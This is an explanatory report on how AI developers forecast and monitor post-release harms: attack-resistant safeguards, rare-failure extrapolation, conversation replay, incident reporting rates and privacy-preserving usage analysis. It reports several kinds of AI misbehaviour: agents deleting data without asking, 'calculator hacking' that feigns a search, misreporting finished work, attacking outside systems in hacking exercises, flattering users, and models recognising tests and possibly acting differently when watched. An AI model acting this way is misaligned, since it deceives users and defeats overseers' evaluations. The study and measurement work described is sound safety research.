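Developers can also try to build in safeguards that keep working after a model is published. The most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, since users can't reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. In several studies, filtered models resisted later harmful training much better than models given safeguards at the end of training. Casper and colleagues report that when independent testers attack these late-stage safeguards, the best have lasted only a few hundred steps of further training. They add that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and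 cost tens of dollars.

Filtering has had failures too. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as expected without the cut. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it a textbook or a search engine. Filtering seems worth doing in fields that depend on specialised facts, but a developer can't count on it to make a risky release safe.

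Tse and colleagues advise developers to set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, and to suspend a release that crosses a red line. If the danger becomes clear only after publication, they say, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. A developer can prepare by deciding whom it would warn, which hosting sites it would ask to remove copies, and what finding would make it keep its next model closed.

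## How much can be forecast before release?

The less a developer will learn after release, the more its plan depends on what it can predict beforehand. OpenAI attacked its own gpt-oss models to predict what a determined criminal could achieve. Planners also need to predict how often a model will fail in everyday use, and for rare failures they have to estimate the rate across billions of requests from a test of a few thousand prompts.

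### A failure once in ten million

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in ten million. If the developer tests it on 10,000 typical requests, the chance of seeing even one such answer is about one in a thousand. A million test requests raise the chance to about 10%, and roughly 30 million raise it to 95%. A service that handles a billion requests a day would give about 100 dangerous answers daily.

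Without usage data, developers usually test a model with prompts that are likely to make it fail. These tests can show which failures are possible, but developers can't estimate from them how often the model will fail in real use unless they know how common those prompts are.

Trying each prompt only once can also mislead, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, helped with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it helped at least once with 74% of the requests.

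### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that a prompt will produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A prompt that produces a bad answer once in a thousand tries will probably look harmless if it is tested once, but its estimated probability suggests that a slightly worse prompt may exist. If the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as more prompts are tested, the developer can estimate how high they will be among far more prompts than it can test.

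The method first converts each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test and notes, for each, the share *S* of prompts that score at least that high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, suggests that near the top the logarithm of this share often falls in a nearly straight line:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

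The slope *a* is negative, since fewer prompts reach the higher scores. To forecast a deployment of *n* prompts, the developer looks for the score that only one prompt in *n* would reach. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives

ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

and *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns that score back into a probability.

The table shows an invented case in which the exponent of *p* on the line happens to halve with every tenfold increase in prompts, so *p* rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and so on.

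| Number of prompts | Forecast chance of a bad answer from the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 6 |

A developer that tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the line predicts that 100,000 prompts would include at least one that gets a bad answer about one in every six times it is tried.

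Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across all *n* prompts, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce a bad answer. A million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

### How far off the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and germs. A version of Claude that doesn't refuse wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. The researchers measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to reply to each prompt with a particular harmful sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of that reply among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

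The line's forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250. It was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

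Those misses matter less than their size suggests, because most of the probabilities were tiny. If a developer forecasts one in a trillion and the truth is one in a billion, the forecast is off by a factor of a thousand, but the plan would be the same either way. Larger tests also made the forecasts more accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

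The forecasts were closer in a smaller trial that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. They were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Another experiment tested forecasts of whether any of thousands of standing instructions would make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 when no instruction in the test had pushed the model past 0.5, which is when a developer most needs the forecast.

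The largest deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting from a thousand prompts to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, a thousand times larger than any the experiments tested. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold at that scale, but checking would have taken millions to billions of prompts.

The method also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same mix as test prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial, but admit that attackers adapt and users find new uses. A developer without usage data can't build the test in either way and can't notice those changes.

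Forecasts may be wrong even when the mix of test prompts matches the mix in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection. They forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word, and the worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. This can happen when a rare kind of prompt is much more dangerous than the rest. In one of their artificial tests, such prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a sample of 44 usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted only to the ordinary prompts cannot predict the effect of the rare ones.

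Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures follow the line used to forecast them. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three in a small model. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to score well without becoming safer.

Estimating each *p* takes many samples, and progress on this problem has been clearer. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer in one try out of ten, and the original is a thousand times less likely to write that answer. The estimate for the original is then one in 10,000. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could shift the probability by several orders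 of magnitude, so a developer still has to know how people phrase their requests.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with logs can test a new model on messages its users wrote. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader examines real traffic so that OpenAI can check the forecast.

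In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast model behavior before release. The conversations ran from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is much better than most safety planners can expect.

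The replays were also good at predicting which problems would get worse. For disallowed content such as hate or extremism, the rate changed by at least half in 13 cases, and the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's existing test, built from real prompts that earlier models had handled badly, was correct in seven, about what chance would produce. Both methods missed the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2, from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies.

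For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the replays with a simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replays were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, though a planner doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the simulation and the live service, and estimate that without them the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The method would still have exposed calculator hacking before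 OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

OpenAI's public summary correctly calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered", but Williams and colleagues registered only the first set before the release, on March 6. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These were still genuine predictions, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4. The March forecasts did not clearly beat OpenAI's existing test (p = 0.13).

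OpenAI says replays can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so a failure that occurs once in ten million is 50 times too rare to measure this way. Replays also depend on whose conversations the developer has. Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and software that calls the models directly. A bank with zero data retention would therefore get a forecast based on other people's chats.

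Agents are harder to replay, because their next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools, with help from a copy of the original code. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. In 34 of them, Astra did something a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 73. Because both figures come from simulations, the evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol is stronger than the evidence for either model's rate. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company.

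### Forecasts for developers without logs

A developer that keeps no logs could make forecasts from public conversations. WildChat is a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 64% of the time.

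That is surprisingly good for a collection that is two to three years old and in which about two thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages. But *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work, than for the rest. People in 2023 were mostly chatting, and their conversations contain little of the long, tool-heavy work that companies now give to agents.

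Outsiders can use the same collection to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misbehaviour. They caution that both methods may mostly detect ordinary faults, such as invented facts.

WildChat looks like a reasonable starting point for a developer of open-weight chat models. But only a comparison with OpenAI's private logs showed that the forecasts were roughly right, and that comparison covered OpenAI's models, earlier versions of which produced the original chats. Another developer would have to assume that forecasts for its own models were as accurate. For a hospital or a classified network, a public collection of chats is probably a poor guide even to the questions people ask.

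In such places, the operator could replay conversations itself. The Brussels hospital has nearly 15,000 conversations from routine use of its assistant. Before installing a new model, it could replay one reply from each on its own server, have a second model grade the results, and send the developer only the failure rates. A failure that occurred once in a thousand replies would show up about 15 times.

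### Models that recognise a test

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves in tests as it will in use. Suppose a coding agent deletes files without permission in one task out of 1,000, but never when it detects a test. If it detects nine tests out of ten, testers will see the behaviour once in 10,000 tasks and forecast a rate ten times too low. More tests of the same kind won't correct the error, because the agent will detect nine out of ten of those too.

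Models are good at telling test transcripts from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of both and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model did best in each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, often because of giveaways such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replays. The gap between replays and real traffic was wider for agents. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of testing in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the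 original traffic, which came from several models.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an attempt to detect this from the model's internal activity. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model internally registered that it might be in a test.

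It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. In the Astra replays, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned testing, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the comparison, but it can't rule out that the models recognised some tests without mentioning it.

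Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, was more cautious about Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Because the model so often showed awareness of being tested, and Apollo had only three days for testing, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. That conclusion seems right, and a safety plan should record such a result as "unknown" instead of "rare".

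Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that its surroundings might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that they are, a forecast based on these runs would overstate how often it would attack real systems. But according to OpenAI's card, other companies' models have attacked real systems after wrongly deciding that parts of their surroundings were simulated, so a planner can't simply discount the 60 runs.

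### A limited release as a sample

A developer can also get a sample of real work by releasing a model to selected users first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. The slow part of the work was now verifying, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. A laboratory test could have shown that the model finds flaws quickly, but probably not that the repair teams would fall behind. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in June.

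A trial with 200 organisations can catch fairly rare failures. If each organisation gave a model 1,000 tasks a day for 30 days, that would total six million tasks, and a failure that occurs once in ten million tasks would have about a 45% chance of appearing. Someone would still have to notice the failure and report it to the developer.

Glasswing, though, is a badly skewed sample of general use. The partners are security teams at organisations that Anthropic selected, and they use the model to protect their own software. Six million of their tasks would reveal almost nothing about what a lonely teenager or a fraudster might ask. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale a week after the June expansion, and it could have learned little from Glasswing about most of that model's new users. To learn about such users, a developer would need a second trial group, drawn at random from ordinary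 customers who agree to let it study their requests for a month.

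## What can be inferred from the incidents that come to light?

Once a model is in general use, a developer without usage data has little to check its forecasts against except reported incidents, and often there are none. The absence of reports is sometimes evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people used the system and on the reporting rate, which is the share of real incidents that reach the planner.

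### How much silence proves

Suppose people use a system *n* times, each use has the same small probability *p* of causing harm, and each harm has a probability *d*, the reporting rate, of reaching the planner. A single use then leads to a report with probability *pd*, and the chance of hearing nothing at all is

(1 − *pd*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*npd*)

This chance falls to 5% when *npd* is about 3. So if the planner has heard nothing, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is

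*p* ≈ 3 / (*nd*)

If the true rate were higher than that, complete silence would have had less than a 5% chance.

If a tool is used a million times without a reported incident, a planner who hears of every incident can put the harm rate below about 3 per million uses. If only 6% of incidents are reported, the bound rises to about 50 per million, so the tool could have harmed 50 people without the planner hearing of any of them.

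The same reasoning applies when a few reports arrive. The table gives the upper bound on harms per million uses, after one million uses.

| Reporting rate | No reports | One report | Five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 15% | 20 | 32 | 70 |
| 6% | 50 | 79 | 175 |
| 1% | 300 | 474 | 1,051 |

A planner who has received five reports through a channel that catches every incident can be more confident that few incidents occurred than one who has received none through a channel that catches 6% of them.

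If either *n* or *d* is unknown, there is no bound on *p*. A planner who knows only *d* can bound the expected number of harms at 3/*d* (50 in the example), but can't tell whether that is out of a million uses or a thousand. A planner who knows only *n* can't bound even the number of harms, because *d* might be zero. Underestimates of *n* and *d* are enough to give a valid bound, though a looser one. For an open-weight model, the traffic of one large hosting service could provide an underestimate of *n*, but an underestimate of *d* is much harder to find.

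The formula also assumes that each incident has an independent chance of being reported, but a broken reporting channel stops all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hospital's reporting form has been out of order all year. The chance of receiving no reports is then at least 10%, however dangerous the drafting tool is, so no number of uses can bring it down to 5%. A weekly test report would remove that doubt with little effort.

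### Reporting rates in medicine

The figure of 6% comes from drug safety, where doctors have long been able to report suspected side effects to national schemes. According to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review drew on 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects researchers detected with those reported. The median estimate was that 94% went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, which would put the bound in the example between 17 and 150 per million.

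Even serious harms often go unreported. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median under-reporting rate was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of cases were reported to the national scheme. By contrast, staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. Because reporting rates vary this much for similar harms, a planner can't safely assume that a rate from one setting applies to another.

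Reporting rates for AI incidents could well be lower than for drug side effects. A doctor who suspects a side effect knows that the patient took the drug, but a family doctor who finds a wrong dose in a discharge letter may not know that a model wrote it. A chatbot's user, however, sees a strange answer at once and may complain within the hour.

The hospital could estimate its own reporting rate as those drug studies did, by closely checking a sample. If two doctors reread 500 letters and found 20 serious errors, of which colleagues had already reported two, the reporting rate would be about 10%. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Even that range would be more useful than Hazell and Shakir's median.

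### Telemetry from cars

Automatic reporting also misses incidents, though it should miss fewer than busy doctors do. Tesla's cars are an unusually well-documented example. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that Tesla did not learn of every Autopilot crash, or even every severe one. Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive-driven device, such as a seat-belt tensioner, and only if the car had a mobile connection and its antenna survived the impact.

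Airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021. This suggests that most ordinary crashes lack the signal Tesla relied on, though the figure covers all makes of car and is not Tesla's reporting rate. Police records are also incomplete. Tesla cites NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of damage-only crashes are never reported to the police.

Tesla's telemetry therefore had a high reporting rate for one kind of crash and a low one for others, so a planner would need a separate bound for each kind. The same applies to an AI developer that relies on safety classifiers. If a classifier for biological weapons flags nothing, that is evidence about biological weapons but not about drug doses.

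In August 2025, NHTSA began to examine why Tesla had filed some crash reports "several months or more" after the crashes, when the rules required them within days of Tesla receiving notice. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault, according to Claims Journal (2025). Until the late reports arrived, counts of Tesla's crashes for those months were too low.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes in glare, dust or similar conditions involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which still needs a supervising driver. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. One of the nine, a fatal crash, happened in November 2023, but Tesla didn't report it until June 27, 2024. The next day, Tesla started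 work on an update to the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly. NHTSA doesn't say whether the report prompted the work. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Ford learned even less from its cars. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examines two crashes from early 2024. Ford heard of the first crash two weeks later through a social media post, and of the second a month later, when investigators contacted the company (Consumer Reports, 2026). Ford was already collecting data from these cars, and one of its programmes had recorded the driver's gaze in the second crash until 23 seconds before the impact. But Ford hadn't designed its telemetry to transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment.

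Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford filed 35 crash reports under the NHTSA order that requires them. NTSB traced at least 16 of the reports to drivers or their representatives. The database lists telemetry as the source of two, but a driver had also reported one of those. Tesla filed 510 reports in about a year. The companies' fleets and systems differ, so the two counts alone can't show whose cars crash more. NHTSA cautions in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer with better telemetry may report more crashes because it knows of more. A planner who ranked AI developers by their number of reported incidents could similarly penalise those that look hardest for incidents.

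NHTSA made the absence of a report harder to interpret when it changed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies used to file a report every month even if they had nothing new, which at least showed that the reporting channel worked. Now they file monthly reports only if certain crashes have occurred.

The order doesn't require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, so *n* is missing as well. In June 2026, two senators urged NHTSA to collect those figures. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they also object that Tesla's own safety statistics count a crash only if Full Self-Driving was on within five seconds of it, while NHTSA uses a 30-second window. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a collision, NHTSA's count would include the crash but Tesla's would not.

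A planner can infer much more from known incidents with a decent count of uses. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of Smart Summon, a feature that brings a parked Tesla to its owner. Electrek reports that NHTSA found 159 incidents in "millions" of sessions, with nearly all of the crashes minor, and concluded that a fraction of 1% of sessions had led to an incident. If "millions" meant two million, that is about 80 incidents per million sessions. If only 6% of incidents were reported, the true figure would be about 1,300 per million, or 0.13%, and NHTSA's conclusion would still hold. It would be wrong only if fewer than about one incident in 125 had been reported. A planner who can't measure the reporting rate can still work out how low it would have to be to change the decision.

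### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

The overlap between two incomplete lists of incidents can sometimes be used to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. They mark some fish, release them, and count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose the hospital's staff report 40 serious errors in discharge letters, family doctors separately report 30, and six errors are on both lists. The staff caught six of the family doctors' 30, or 20%. If they caught 20% of all errors too, their 40 reports imply a total of 200. In general, with lists of size *A* and *B* that share *m* incidents, the estimated total is

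*N* ≈ *AB* / *m*

The two lists contain 64 different errors, so about 136 remain unseen.

Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Severe incidents tend to violate this condition because they are more likely to be noticed by the people compiling both lists. Suppose there are 100 severe incidents, each with a 60% chance of appearing on each list, and 400 mild ones, each with a 5% chance. Each list would have about 80 incidents, and about 37 would be on both. The estimated total would be 80 × 80 / 37, or about 173, instead of the actual 500.

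The estimate can also be too high. This happens if patients who complain to the hospital don't tell their family doctor, so the lists overlap less, or if nobody recognises that two descriptions are of the same incident. If no overlap is found, the formula gives no answer. The estimate also leaves out any incident that had no chance of reaching either list.

The Autopilot investigation shows how a bad estimate can look convincing. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) counts 467 relevant crashes after removing duplicates. Tesla supplied 259, and 421 came from the press or from reports that NHTSA ordered manufacturers to file. The two lists must share at least 213 crashes, so the capture-recapture formula gives a total of at most about 512, which would mean that NHTSA found over 90% of them. But Tesla probably supplied most of both lists, because it had to file the ordered reports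 about its own cars. Crashes that Tesla never heard about would usually be missing from both lists, so the estimate is probably too low.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is probably the first place to look for a public list of AI incidents. Volunteers and researchers have built it from public submissions, and it accepts alleged harms and near misses. The OECD runs a monitor that searches the news for AI-related harm, and a third collection, AIAAIC, also takes submissions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these collections and finds that they define an incident differently. For example, the OECD's definition requires actual harm, while AIAAIC includes events that could have caused it.

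*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that the entries are mostly news events. In one, New Orleans police used facial recognition that the city had banned. That is worth recording, but it describes a police force's conduct and gives little information about how often the software fails. A wrong dose in one patient's letter would rarely make the news, even if the same error occurred in a hundred hospitals.

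Changes in reporters' interests can also create false trends. If 1,000 serious incidents happen every year and the press covers 2% of them one year and 4% the next, the database's count doubles from 20 to 40 although nothing has become more dangerous. Estimating the total from the overlap between two databases doesn't solve this, because both depend on the press. They would share many of the same incidents, which would make the estimate too low.

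Safety planners can best use the databases as a list of things that have gone wrong somewhere. A single credible entry can show that a plan has left out a type of failure. Planners cannot work out how common that failure is from any number of entries, because they know neither the number of uses nor the reporting rate.

Near misses could support better estimates of harm because they are more common than harm itself. If one near miss in 100 leads to harm, and a million uses produce no report of a near miss at a 6% reporting rate, the upper bound on harm falls from 50 per million uses to 0.5. The planner would have to know what fraction of near misses lead to harm, and people may be less willing to report something that turned out fine. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

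### Does missing evidence mean missing monitoring?

For *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and misinformation. They used software to search the reports for signs that companies had met nine provisions of law or official guidance. One was Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. The search found no evidence of such monitoring in 77.1% of the incidents, which the paper describes as non-compliance.

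News reports are a poor source of evidence of monitoring, because a journalist who writes about a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe the software company's monitoring programme. The study counted 45 of the 480 incidents (9.4%) as at least partly compliant. The count would have been the same if every company had monitored its system and reporters had mentioned the monitoring in 9.4% of cases. The true share of companies that monitored could therefore be anywhere from about 9% to 100%.

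The result is also distorted because some incidents never become public. Suppose half of all companies monitor their systems well, and each half has 100 incidents. The companies that monitor well fix 90 of theirs before anyone outside notices, while all 100 of the others become public. Companies that don't monitor well then account for 100 of the 110 public incidents, or 91%, even though they make up only half of all companies. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably misses incidents that companies resolve internally.

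The study's legal comparison also has problems. The EU did not adopt the AI Act until June 2024, so a company could not have violated it in 2021. The study applied Article 72 to its whole sample, but the article covers only high-risk systems.

Mumtaz and colleagues consider another result their most important. Companies complied at least partly with Article 72 in 87.5% of the 24 incidents they detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders detected. The gap is less impressive than it looks because the software used the way an incident was detected as one sign of monitoring, so a company that found its own incident was likely to count as monitoring almost by definition. Their statistical test (p < 0.001) can't correct for that.

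The study establishes that outsiders can seldom check from the public record whether a company was monitoring its system. This is a problem for regulators and customers, but it is a finding about disclosure, not monitoring. Measuring monitoring would require asking a random sample of companies for their records.

### Collecting reports from users

Dai and colleagues propose a scheme called aggregated individual reporting, in which people who use or are affected by a particular AI system report their own bad experiences with it directly to an administrator. The administrator combines the reports over time and acts when a pattern emerges. It could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that does all of this.

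Dai and colleagues model their approach on the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Analysts there look for problems reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, because any one patient's illness could be a coincidence. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, soon after COVID-19 vaccination began. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the raised risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues think analysts could have confirmed this sooner if they had compared groups from the start.

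Such comparisons are useful because the reporting rate can cancel out. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and 30 of every 1,000 applicants from one group report unfair treatment, compared with 10 of every 1,000 from another. If both groups are equally likely to report a problem, the first experiences it three times as often, whatever the reporting rate is. If the first group might be up to twice as likely to report, it still experiences the problem at least one and a half times as often. The administrator needs to know how many people in each group applied and the most the groups' reporting rates could differ, but not the rates themselves.

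Social media already brings some incidents to light, but unevenly. Dai and colleagues argue that users' complaints about the flattering GPT-4o update moved OpenAI to act partly because the flattery was funny, easy to show in a screenshot and experienced by nearly everyone. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but no comparably decisive response followed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this problem was also harder to fix. Even so, a formal reporting scheme should help to reveal faults like this one, which affect few people and develop slowly.

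Reports from individuals have weaknesses that a better form can't fix. Organised groups can flood a scheme with complaints, and most people may never hear that it exists. Almost no misuse will be reported unless victims can file reports too. But the scheme seems well worth trying for faults that users dislike, particularly where the developer can't see the conversations. A hospital or a military network could collect its users' reports locally and send the developer only the patterns.

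Even a host with good automatic monitoring needs people to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Yet Sidhu and colleagues also read 11 developers' published safety frameworks and found that only six explicitly described a reporting channel. The other five developers may have channels that they describe elsewhere.

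Some of the open problems they list directly affect rate calculations. If one faulty update gives 10,000 people the same wrong answer, it could count as one incident or as 10,000, and a planner who mixes the two methods can't calculate a rate. They suggest filing an initial report quickly, adding to it later, and marking each answer as known, estimated or unknown.

Anyone who reports an incident should also say how they learned of it, and the company should say how many times people used the system in that period. NHTSA's database records how the company learned of many crashes, which is how the NTSB could tell that Ford had learned almost nothing from its telemetry. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report usage, so nobody can work out from its database how often either company's cars crash.

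## Can use be measured without reading conversations?

To find out how often a chatbot goes wrong on medical questions, a developer needs to know how many medical questions people ask it. Its staff could read a sample of conversations, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and many would object. Developers have tried to address this by having a language model read the conversations and describe them in groups, or by adding random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out what any one person contributed.

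### Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the first kind that Anthropic built. The system starts with a random sample of conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A small model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then uses these numbers to sort the summaries into groups, often thousands of them.

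Clio then drops every group with too few conversations or too few accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model reads some of the summaries and writes a title and description. A last check removes any group whose description still contains private information. Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group, but no conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a planner who assumed 2% of use was medical could afford to check that figure every week.

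Nobody has to choose the groups in advance, so Clio can reveal uses that nobody expected. Anthropic used it to find many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each conversation looked harmless, but Anthropic investigated, found coordinated abuse and removed the accounts. Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had flagged requests for help with a résumé or with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed sexually explicit text in translation requests.

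To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic. On a second set, which covered topics such as drug manufacturing and dangerous home surgery, its accuracy was 84%. They attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about these topics, which also made the test conversations worse. A safety planner should still use the lower figure, because conversations like these matter most to the plan.

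To test privacy, the researchers had a model rate how easily someone could identify a person or small group from the text at each stage. About 10% of 5,000 real conversations contained private information. The figure fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and none of the final group descriptions contained any. The rating model had been correct on 98% of a separate test set.

### Outside researchers try it

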